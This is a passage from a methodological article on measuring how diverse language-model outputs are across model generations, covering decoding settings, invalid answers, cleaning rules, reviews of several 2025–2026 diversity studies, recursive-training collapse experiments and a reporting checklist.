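| Llama 3.1 8B base, plain examples | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, formatted examples | 9.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, final version | 1.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B (built on Llama 3.1), final version | 1.7% |

Changing only the layout of the examples roughly doubled the failure rate for Llama and nearly tripled it for Olmo. Among tuned models, older releases often fail more, but the differences are much smaller. The rate fell from 3.5% for Gemma 2 to 0.9% for Gemma 4, and from 2.4% to 1.8% over three GLM releases, but it rose from 1.5% to 2.2% in the Qwen line.

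Raising the temperature has a similar effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested versions of a small Phi-3 model on 193 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Some versions had extra training on posts from a particular group, such as Germans or liberals, and others only had a prompt describing the group. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the variance of the answers by 8% in the trained versions and 15% in the prompted ones, but also produced many more invalid answers.

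Their procedure discards invalid answers before computing the variance, so broken text shouldn't account for the increase. But at a temperature of 0.9, it discarded between 5.5% and 14.4% of the trained versions' answers and between 5.1% and 6.2% of the prompted versions' answers, with particularly heavy losses on questions with numeric answer scales. If a comparison between versions pools the remaining answers, some questions will therefore have more weight in one version than in the other.

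Errors can also lower a diversity score. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so a model that refuses often can look repetitive even if its real answers vary.

### A failed format, a wordy model and wrong answers

Parikh's study of answer formats gives the clearest case of false diversity. When asked for CSV, the Granite model in the panel produced it correctly only about 1% of the time. When it didn't, the script used the last word of Granite's output as the answer. Since few other models gave those words as answers, Granite's surprisal rose by 1.49 bits, as if its answers had become 2.8 times less likely on average. This rise was larger than DeepSeek v3.2's fall in surprisal under JSON.

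This is why Parikh's averages for each format leave out models that didn't follow it reliably. For XML, the exclusion changed the drop in surprisal from 0.19 bits across all 44 models to 0.23 bits among the 41 that complied. A tester comparing two models can't drop one of them. If either model fails this badly, their outputs in that format can't be usefully compared, and the tester should choose a format that both can produce.

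Valid answers can also mislead. Wordiness and formatting made ERNIE 4.5 an outlier in Parikh's census pilot, but when limited to one word, it scored 1.38 bits and gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

Mechanical checks miss some errors. Phi-4 was the most unusual model in the census, and 32% of its answers were given by no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the others were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. If a third of Phi-4's unique answers are wrong, the errors make up about 10% of all its answers, and removing them would lower its score from 5.30 bits to roughly 4.8. The next model scored 3.68, so errors would explain about a third of Phi-4's lead.

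Wrong answers also raised one of the diversity scores for Olmo 3. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Think models, the score for contradictions between answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on a set of algebra problems. Embedding distance stayed the same, and accuracy fell by 18% and 28%, respectively. The contradiction score rose mainly because the models made more mistakes, and wrong solutions with different results contradict each other.

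### Measuring all outputs and correct outputs

If a task has answers that software can check, a tester can measure how much of a diversity loss comes from removing errors. Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance twice for six such tasks, once over all 16 outputs for a prompt ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones only ($D_c$), which requires at least two correct outputs. The share of the loss that persists among correct outputs is

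$$\text{persisting share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

A share near 100% means correct answers narrowed about as much as the whole set, while a share near zero means the tuned model mostly stopped making varied mistakes.

| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.4% |
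| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% |

The final reasoning version's distance fell by 0.153 on IFEval and by 0.202 on MBPP. Applying the shares to those figures shows that correct answers narrowed by about 0.13 on IFEval and 0.08 on MBPP. A tester who didn't separate correct answers from the rest would have concluded that MBPP lost more diversity, even though its correct answers narrowed less than IFEval's.

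The HumanEval figure is less reliable because the base model solved so few problems. If its first-try success rate of 1.6% held for all 16 samples per problem, it wrote about 42 correct programs across the 164 problems. At most 21 problems could then have had the two correct programs needed for $D_c$.

The result for programs may also depend on the metric. Karouzos and colleagues compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which represent a program's structure regardless of its variable names. They report an average distance of 0.53 for the final reasoning version on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP, and conclude that tuning made correct programs more alike in structure. Because these two figures come from different benchmarks, we can't use them to tell how much diversity was lost on either one.

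Varied errors can be useful in majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers. On the algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the final reasoning version with reasoning off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15% from voting, compared with 7% for the other. Scattered mistakes explain this more directly than the diversity of the correct answers, which Karouzos and colleagues credit, because a vote counts only the final result, and that is the same for every correct solution. A right answer with 49% of the votes wins if the wrong answers all differ but loses if they all agree. This is one reason to report the score for all outputs even when the main interest is in correct ones.

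### When one model has more correct answers

Comparing only correct answers creates a selection bias toward tuned models, which usually have more of them. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a rare one, which raises any score that counts different answers, including the Vendi Score. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right and the tuned models about 15. The base model's correct answers still had a higher Vendi Score, 1.7 compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the tuned models. With equal numbers of correct answers, the gap would probably have been larger.

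In other cases the unequal numbers can reverse the order. Suppose an old model gives six correct solutions, using method A three times, B twice and C once. Its successor gives 15, using A ten times, B three times, and C and D once each. The successor uses four methods and the old model three. To compare them fairly, the tester can ask how many methods would appear in six solutions drawn at random from the successor's 15. If method $i$ appears $n_i$ times among $n$ solutions, the expected number in a sample of $m$ is

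$$E_m = \sum_i \left[1 - \binom{n-n_i}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}\right].$$

This gives 2.6 for the successor, below the old model's 3. For scores without such a formula, the tester can draw many random sets of $m$ answers from the larger group, score each set and average the results.

Mean pairwise distance has no built-in tendency to rise with the number of answers, but the two models' averages cover different prompts. The measure needs at least two correct answers per prompt, which the base model produces mainly on easy prompts and the tuned model produces on hard ones too. Keeping only prompts on which both models have at least $m$ correct answers solves this, but the result then describes the easier prompts, where the loss of diversity may be greater. After the first stage of tuning, the Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K but 54% on harder geometry problems.

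A larger $m$ gives a more stable score for each prompt but leaves fewer prompts. The tester can also keep sampling until both models have enough correct answers. This works for a model that is right half the time, but at a success rate of 1.6%, eight correct answers would take about 500 attempts per prompt.

### Counting the variety a user can use

Comparing equal numbers of correct answers suits a study of training, because it shows how varied a model is when it succeeds. A user who draws 16 answers cares how many different correct methods they contain. In the example above, that user gets four from the successor and three from the old model, partly because of the old model's failures. Equalizing the counts removes the effect of those failures.

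*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures effective semantic diversity, which is the diversity of outputs that meet a quality threshold. It uses judge models in place of human raters for natural-language tasks, and it runs the programs for code tasks. Two programs that look different but do the same thing can then count as one idea. A related paper, *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?*, explains that a tester can evaluate hundreds of thousands of open-ended programs cheaply because executing code shows what it does.

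Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences, especially with RL, had less varied vocabulary and syntax. But according to Qiu and colleagues' summary of the study, less raw diversity does not necessarily mean less effective diversity. Effective diversity can rise just because more answers are good, even if the good answers are no more varied. A tester who sees it rise should check the success rate before concluding that training made the good answers more varied.

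This method leaves the sampling settings unchanged and removes poor answers afterwards, whereas the quality-matching method described earlier adjusts the temperature. The choice of threshold matters just as much, because a high one can discard strange but usable answers. A judge's preference for one model's style can distort this comparison too.

### Cleaning the answers

The order of the steps matters. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, discard any answer that contains leaked reasoning, but a tester who strips the reasoning first can keep the answer that follows.

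1. Strip leftover template markers and reasoning text, and cut a base model's output where it starts a new question. Keep the raw output in a separate file.
2. Normalize markup by removing heading symbols, bold markers and bullets from the copy used to score content. For short answers, also merge plurals and spelling variants.
3. Flag refusals, off-topic replies, unfinished answers and empty outputs, giving a reason for each.
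4. Report the share of valid answers for each model, along with the reasons for the invalid ones.
5. Score all the answers, then only the valid ones, with the same number of answers per prompt from each model both times.

The tester should write the rules before seeing any scores and apply them to both models. The rules need to be specific. For one-word answers, Parikh discards replies of more than 15 words, bare acknowledgments and single letters, and counts "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" as one dinosaur. The format study needed another rule because some models returned the placeholder or the category name, such as "[city]" when asked for a city. Removing these replies reduced the apparent rise in surprisal for square brackets from 0.16 bits to 0.13.

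For longer answers, the third step needs people or a judge model. Qiu and colleagues told their judge to ignore quality, accuracy and length, and to pass an answer unless a listed fault clearly applied. This lenient rule suits a diversity study because a strict judge might reject an answer just for being unusual. A person should still check some passed and some rejected answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them.

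Validity rates belong in the main results because they help explain the diversity scores. If the new model is less diverse over all answers but equally diverse over valid ones, the drop came from the new model making fewer errors. If it is less diverse on both, its valid answers have also become less varied. An as-served comparison should report refusals separately, since users receive them and a newer model may refuse more or fewer requests.

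Rescoring with stricter cleaning rules shows whether the choice of rules affects the results. When Parikh removed every answer taken from a multi-word reply and every answer that repeated the category word, the ranking of the 105 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.999). This check is more important for free-form answers, because cleaning them involves many more choices.

### When formatting should stay

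Removing markup is right if we want to know whether a model's ideas vary, but not if we want to know whether its answers look alike to readers or whether later models will train on text that all has the same layout.

Qiu and colleagues tested how much form affects readers' judgments of similarity. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical), with three raters per pair. They first rated overall similarity and, a day later, rated meaning and form separately. Overall similarity correlated more strongly with meaning (0.71, controlling for form) than with form (0.33, controlling for meaning).

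Ratings of three extra pairs suggest the same conclusion. The answers in each pair differed in meaning, but the researchers had edited both to include headings, bullets, bold text and stock opening and closing phrases. Readers rated these pairs less similar in meaning than ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity (2.1 compared with 2.6) but slightly more similar overall (2.4 compared with 2.1). Three pairs are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers had also edited some of the 90 main pairs to vary their form more, so form may matter less in ordinary answers.

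Embedding similarity between whole answers is a poor substitute for these judgments. It correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the second correlation could be due to chance. Whether the two answers used lists correlated much more strongly with form, at 0.59. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave a correlation of 0.61 with meaning. Some of that improvement may come from removing markup, which Qiu and colleagues did before matching sentences but not before computing whole-answer similarity.

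These results suggest that formatting generally has little effect on embeddings, yet it helped make ERNIE an outlier in Parikh's pilot. These findings are compatible, since a weak correlation over many pairs doesn't rule out a large effect for one model with an extreme style. Embedding models may also differ in how sensitive they are to formatting. A tester can check this by adding headings and bullets to some saved answers and measuring how far their embeddings move.

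It is safer to measure content and form separately, each on a suitable version of the text. Qiu and colleagues used the following versions.

| What the metric measures | Text it uses |
|---|---|
| Length and whole-answer embedding | The raw answer |
| Shared wording | Markup, web addresses and code blocks removed |
| Matching sentences | Tables also removed, and the rest split into sentences |
| Vocabulary, grammar and punctuation | Prose only |
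| Headings, lists and bold text | The original markup |

For a yes-or-no feature such as list use, a simple measure of diversity is the chance that two answers to the same prompt differ in that feature. If a share $p$ of the answers contains a list, that chance is $2p(1-p)$. A model that uses lists half the time scores 0.50, and a successor that uses them 95% of the time scores about 0.10. Stripping the bullets would hide this drop in diversity, and scoring content with the bullets left in would mix it with changes in what the answers say.

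## Checking published comparisons across generations

The choice of metric can change what a study finds about model generations. From 2024 to 2026, answers from different models became more similar on one measure of meaning and less similar on another. Published studies also differ in their settings, prompts and sample sizes, so a reader should check these and the metric before comparing results.

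### A checklist

1. Which diversity does the score measure: variety within one model's answers, differences between models, or variety across a whole collection of texts?
2. Which decoding settings did the researchers request, and did they check that the service applied them?
3. What did each model receive, including the chat template, system prompt, examples and reasoning mode?
4. Which units of text did the metric use, and how long were the answers?
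5. Which answers, prompts or models did the researchers leave out, and did one generation lose more than another?
6. How many answers per prompt, prompts and models does the result rest on?

If an answer is missing, the result may still be right, but something besides training may have contributed to it. The reader can then ask whether that factor would raise or lower the score.

### What four studies measured and found

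Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that models from different providers have grown more alike since 2023. They gave 68 models ten objects from the Alternate Uses Task, which tests creativity by asking for unusual uses of everyday things, and 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real user queries. They divided the 27 months in which the models were released into nine consecutive periods and measured the embedding distance between providers in each. The distance fell by 0.01385 per period on the creativity test and 0.00167 on the user queries. Over the eight steps from the first period to the last, this amounts to a drop of about 0.11 from a starting value near 0.50 on the creativity test, and about 0.013 from a starting value near 0.34 on the user queries.

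Qiu and colleagues studied one release per year from 2024 to 2026 in each of five open-weight model families. Within models, 22 of their 25 metrics changed significantly, and on 17 of those a model's own answers became more alike. Between models, 21 metrics changed significantly, and on 14 of those different models' answers became less alike.

In Parikh's census, surprisal falls with release order across six major providers (correlation −0.27; p = 0.042, from shuffling release order within each model line). Within size classes, the correlation weakens to −0.12 (p = 0.42), though surprisal still falls in the GPT, Grok, Gemini Flash and flagship Qwen lines.

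Among Claude models, surprisal fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then partly recovered to between 1.67 and 1.98 for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Other recent releases, such as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, stayed low. Without Claude, the correlation within size classes is −0.40 (p = 0.014). Parikh decided to exclude Claude only after seeing the data, so this result is exploratory rather than a confirmatory test.

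*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares six base models from 2023 with six tuned models that it labels 2025. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for New York Times stories, given the headline and the first three words. A grammar program labeled the constructions in each sentence and the grammatical type of each word, such as a verb that takes an object. The entropy of these labels was lower for the newer models, especially for word types, but hardly changed between the two periods in the newspaper's own paragraphs.

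The table applies the checklist to all four.

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Parikh | Gude and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity measured | Between providers, among models released around the same time | Within and between models | One model's answers against all other models' | Across all of one model's paragraphs |
| Settings requested | T = 1, top-p 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1 | T = 0.7, top-p 0.92, top-k 50, repetition penalty 1.05 |
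| Settings applied | Not tested | Not tested, but run on the researchers' own hardware | Tested at T = 0, which 47 of 105 models ignored | Not tested |
| Prompt format | Same prompts, with system prompt and reasoning mode not stated | Same prompts, reasoning off, system prompt not stated | Same prompts, no system prompt, default reasoning | Plain text for 2023 models, system prompt and instructions for 2025 models |
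| Text units | Whole answers | Whole answers, sentences, words and markup | One-word answers | Grammatical constructions and word types |
| Exclusions | About 3% of answers | Mostly under 4% of answers, and 21 of 300 prompts | 0.5% of answers | 1.5–3.6% of model sentences, which the grammar program could not parse |
| Samples | 1 answer to each of 110 prompts | At least 30 answers to each of 279 prompts | 8 answers to each of 96 prompts | 1 paragraph per headline, about 26,000–51,000 sentences per model |

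### Disagreements that come from measuring different things

Patel and Qiu both found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026 in Qiu's data. Their studies seem to contradict each other because Qiu and colleagues also used metrics that showed increases. The distance between models rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence, and it rose slightly on two measures of shared wording. Newer models may therefore cover the same topic in more similar ways overall while making different points in different words.

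A fall in between-model distance can also come entirely from models becoming more repetitive. Let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be the average cosine distances between two answers from the same model, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the averages of each model's answer vectors after scaling every vector to length 1. The average distance between an answer from A and an answer from B is then

$$D_{AB} = \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{2}.$$

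The first term is the models' own variety, and the second depends only on how far apart their average answers are. Across 18 current models, Qiu and colleagues measured an average embedding distance of 0.101 within models and 0.176 between them, so the models' own variety makes up 57% of the between-model distance. If the within-model distance fell by 0.018, the between-model distance would fall by 10% even if the average answers stayed as far apart as before.

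Patel and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, so their data can't separate the two terms. The falling slope could mean that each model repeats itself more or that the models' typical answers have moved closer together. Either way, people who consult several assistants get more similar answers.

When a study samples each model repeatedly, subtracting the within-model distance from the between-model distance helps separate differences between models from variation within each one. One of Qiu's metrics measures how common a model's words are in everyday English. The average difference on this metric fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within models and rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between them. The gap therefore grew from 0.041 to 0.103, which is good evidence that these models' vocabularies became more different.

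The census differs from these measures because it compares each model's answers with a pool from all periods. If every new model switched from "oak" to "maple", the new models would agree with one another as much as before, so a comparison like Patel's would show no change. In the census they would look more unusual, because the pool still contains the older models' "oak" answers. Models released together could therefore be converging even though the census shows no clear overall trend.

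Recent models outnumber older ones in the census, which could make the recent models' answers look more conventional than they are. Parikh checked for this by scoring every model against pools with equal numbers of models from three periods. The ranking barely changed (correlation 0.986).

Each model wrote only one paragraph per headline, so Gude's result can't confirm or contradict a claim about repeated answers to one prompt. It also doesn't conflict with Qiu's finding that models now differ more from one another in vocabulary richness, because richness can fall in every model while the differences between models grow.

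### Differences that could come from settings

Reasoning may have caused part of the decline in two of the studies. The earliest models had no reasoning mode, many later ones reason by default, and in the census most models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. Parikh reports the average effect of switching reasoning off but doesn't report the trend by release order with it off, so a change in defaults could explain some of the decline within model lines. Patel and colleagues don't state the reasoning mode, so the same could be true of their trend. However, Qiu and colleagues turned reasoning off where models offered it, and embedding distance still fell, so this kind of decline can occur without reasoning, at least in those five families.

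Patel's requested temperature is less of a concern. The study used OpenRouter, as the census did, but a temperature of 1 is a common default, so a service that ignored the request may well have sampled at 1 anyway. It is less certain that the requested top-p of 1 was applied, since some services use 0.98 or 0.99, but removing 1–2% of the probability at each token would probably change the meaning of whole answers only slightly.

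The top-p of 0.9 in Qiu's study could have a larger effect on newer models if their distributions are more peaked. As an invented example, suppose two old models choose between "oak" and "maple", one with probabilities of 60% and 40% and the other with the reverse. Their successors keep the same favorites but give them 90%. If distance is the chance that two answers differ, the results are as follows.

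| Models and settings | Within-model distance | Between-model distance |
|---|---|---|
| Old models, no truncation | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| New models, no truncation | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| New models, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

When two models' distributions sharpen around different favorites, each model becomes more repetitive and the two become less alike. Qiu and colleagues report this pattern for several metrics. In this example, truncation exaggerates both changes without reversing them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that distances may change under other decoding settings, and running the same models at a top-p of 1 would show by how much.

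Answer length could affect the distance between lists on Patel's creativity test, because the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. Two lists of 30 uses for a brick will both include most of the obvious ones, while two lists of five may not. Longer lists could therefore lower the distance even if models choose uses the same way as before. The paper does not report list lengths, and it leaves checks of sampling parameters, prompt wording, response length and model size to future work.

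Gude's study has the largest difference in conditions. The 2023 models were base models that continued the headline and opening words. The 2025 models had a system prompt that called them professional journalists, and instructions to write one paragraph of several sentences with no title, bullets or preamble. These instructions could by themselves reduce the variety of constructions, because they rule out some forms of text and encourage a uniform style. Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models avoid names, dates and quotations because developers trained them to make fewer factual errors. That is plausible, but the prompt could also explain it, and they did not test this.

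The headlines also came from different months, but this probably explains little, because the journalists' own paragraphs were about equally diverse in both periods. Including human text from both periods is a strength of the design.

The 2025 models also wrote longer sentences, averaging 26–30 tokens compared with 18–19 for the 2023 models. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up 35–39% of the older models' output but 1–4% of the newer models', and fragments fell from at least 10% to 2%. Short sentences and fragments have their own constructions, so having fewer of them probably lowers the score.

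Gude and colleagues grouped sentences by length when they measured how long the grammar program took to analyze them, but not when they measured diversity. Grouping changed the comparison for at least one pair of models. Over all sentences, the program took 4.7 seconds per sentence for the old Mistral model and 7.4 for the new one, but for sentences of 41–45 tokens, it took 48 and 50 seconds. The diversity scores could also be compared within length groups.

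### How far the samples reach

Patel's and Qiu's error estimates cover different kinds of uncertainty. Patel and colleagues refitted their trend 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each provider in each release group. All 1,000 slopes were negative on both prompt sets, so the trend's direction does not depend on which model represents a provider. But they did not vary the prompts, and the creativity test has only ten objects.

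Qiu and colleagues instead resampled the prompts 10,000 times and kept the 15 models fixed. Five families give only ten pairs of models per year, and one unusual release affects four of those pairs. Their results are precise for these models but less certain for models in general. The count of 14 out of 21 metrics also depends on the choice of metrics, since related ones, such as whether an answer contains a list and how many items the list has, count separately.

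The earliest of the nine release groups in Patel's series contain few models, so those models have the most influence on the fitted line. Because the groups span unequal lengths of time, a slope per group can't be converted into a slope per year. On the user queries, most of the decline comes after the start of 2025.

Exclusions are small in all four studies, but they can matter for individual models. In Patel's data, Qwen3.6 Max Preview has usable answers for only two of the ten objects, so its distances on the creativity test are based on those two. One MiniMax model has no usable answers.

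A comparison can also mix models from different training stages. The Olmo model in Qiu's 2026 comparison had gone through preference optimization but not reinforcement learning, because its developers had released no later version. The missing stage probably makes little difference. When Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages, the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimization and 0.164 after reinforcement learning.

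Gude's paper gives conflicting sizes for some of its datasets. One table lists 26,102 sentences for the 2025 newspaper articles and another lists 24,053. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures are 37,825 and 26,498. Entropy estimates rise slightly with sample size, so the correct counts matter, though the effect is probably small with this many sentences.

### What the published results leave open

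None of these possible confounds has been shown to reverse a result. Some questions do need new runs, which are listed below.

| Open question | Runs that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did providers' typical answers move closer, or did each model become more repetitive? | Ten or more answers per prompt from Patel's models, scored within and between models |
| How much of the decline in the census comes from reasoning defaults? | The release-order analysis with reasoning off wherever a model allows it |
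| How much did truncation add to the changes in Qiu's data? | The same 15 models at a top-p of 1 |
| Did tuning or the new prompt reduce grammatical variety in news text? | Base and tuned versions of the newer models on the plain prompt, and the tuned versions on the instruction prompt too |

The runs with Patel's models are the most urgent, because providers may soon withdraw the oldest ones.

### When models train on text from earlier models

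In a recursive-training experiment, researchers train each new model on text generated by the previous one to see whether diversity or quality collapses over successive rounds. Decoding settings play two different roles in such an experiment.

The settings used to generate the training text are part of the treatment. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that a low temperature or a small top-p or top-k removes rare events from that text, so the next model is not trained on them. The settings used to test each generation are a possible confound, because they change the measured diversity without changing the weights.

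Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos varied the decoding method in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles and had them continue passages from those articles. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine rounds. Their diversity score measures repetition within a single text by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word runs. The printed formula subtracts each share from 1, which would reverse the scale, so the published scores probably leave that step out. The human text scores 88.8 out of 100.

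| Decoding method | GPT-2, start | GPT-2, round 9 | SmolLM2, start | SmolLM2, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 16.8 | 10.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| T = 0.9 | 87.8 | 25.1 | 83.0 | 24.4 |
| Top-k 50 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 82.6 | 57.4 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 47.4 |
| T = 1, no truncation | 94.9 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 91.6 |

The "start" columns show the effect of test settings alone. All six GPT-2 models had so far trained only on human text and predicted it almost equally well, yet their scores range from 1.0 to 94.9.

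Each row uses one decoding method throughout, so the change across a row comes from the rounds of training. Comparing rows at round 9 is harder, because both the training text and the test settings differ. For GPT-2, the model trained at T = 0.9 scores 62 points below the one trained with top-p. At the start, the two methods differed by only 4 points, so training probably accounts for most of the gap. But we can't rule out from the table that a lower temperature may reduce diversity more in a model whose output has already become less diverse.

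Perplexity on human text helps here because it requires no sampling, although, like bits per byte, it measures prediction rather than diversity. After nine rounds, GPT-2's perplexity had risen from about 29 to 78 when the training text was generated with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and keeps the most probable one, and to between 45 and 59 with the four random sampling methods. The difference was larger for SmolLM2, whose perplexity rose from 13 to 89 with beam search and to between 15 and 24 with the other methods. The decoding method used for the training text therefore changed what the models learned, whatever the test settings were.

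The best-known result in the field is model collapse, which Shumailov and others described in a 2024 paper. According to Drayson and colleagues, that paper used beam search, and earlier experiments on language models each used a single decoding method. The loss of diversity may be smaller or larger with another method. The same caution applies to a 2024 study by Guo and others of recursive training on synthetic text, which Drayson and colleagues cite for a drastic loss of diversity. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes later arguments that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

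A model can also score high on diversity when its output has degraded. GPT-2 trained on untruncated samples ended with a diversity score of 99.8, higher than that of human text. But its score for resemblance to human writing, where 100 means a close resemblance, fell from 90 to 7, so probably much of the variety was nonsense.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, explain why the training-text settings have such an effect. If a model with parameters $\theta$ trains on exact samples from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the expected update is zero:

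$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Training on a sampled answer raises that answer's probability, but across all possible answers these updates cancel out. Top-p sampling prevents this because it excludes unlikely answers, so their updates are missing. Training twice on the same answers also prevents it, because the second pass uses answers sampled before the first pass changed the model.

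To test this, Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the cycle. They varied the sampling and the number of passes separately. The table shows how much of the original next-token entropy remained after four rounds.

| Training text | Two passes | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 40% | 79% |
| No truncation | 54% | 101% |

Both changes helped, and together they kept entropy flat, though only one training run tested the combination. Making one pass over the answers instead of two also halves the number of training steps. Two passes over half of the answers took the same number of steps as one pass over all of them, and 60% of the entropy remained. Fewer steps therefore explain about half of the improvement from 40% to 79%, and avoiding repetition explains the rest.

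This argument applies less directly to Drayson's experiment, in which every round restarted from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the previous round's model. Small samples also add random changes that can build up over rounds. That may be why untruncated sampling worked well for SmolLM2 but gave GPT-2 the worst perplexity of the four random methods.

Researchers can use a crossed design to separate the two roles of decoding in a recursive experiment. They save the weights from every round and test each model twice, first with a common rule, preferably a temperature of 1 without truncation, and then with the rule that produced its training text. The first test shows what training did to the weights, and the second shows the text that the next generation would learn from.

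### What a report must disclose

A report that compares generations should include at least the following, so that readers can go through the checklist themselves.

1. The exact name, size and training stage of every model, the host and numerical precision, and the dates of the runs.
2. The formula for each diversity score, with any embedding model and reference pool it uses, and whether it compares answers within a model, between models or across a collection.
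3. Every decoding setting requested, the reasoning mode and length limit, and the result of a temperature-compliance test for hosted models.
4. The full text sent to each model, including the template, system prompt and examples. If a service hides part of it, the report should include the request and say so.
5. The text unit for each score, any cleaning of the text, and the average answer length for each model in words or characters.
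6. The number of prompts and of answers per prompt, the rules for discarding answers, and the share of valid answers for each model.
7. An interval for each difference, with a statement of whether the researchers resampled prompts, models or both.
8. Any condition that changed partway through a series, with the overlap runs that connect the two parts.
9. For recursive training, the settings for both the training text and the test, the share of human text, the number of passes, and whether each round starts from the original model or the previous one.
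10. The raw answers, or a sample of them if licenses or privacy prevent full release.
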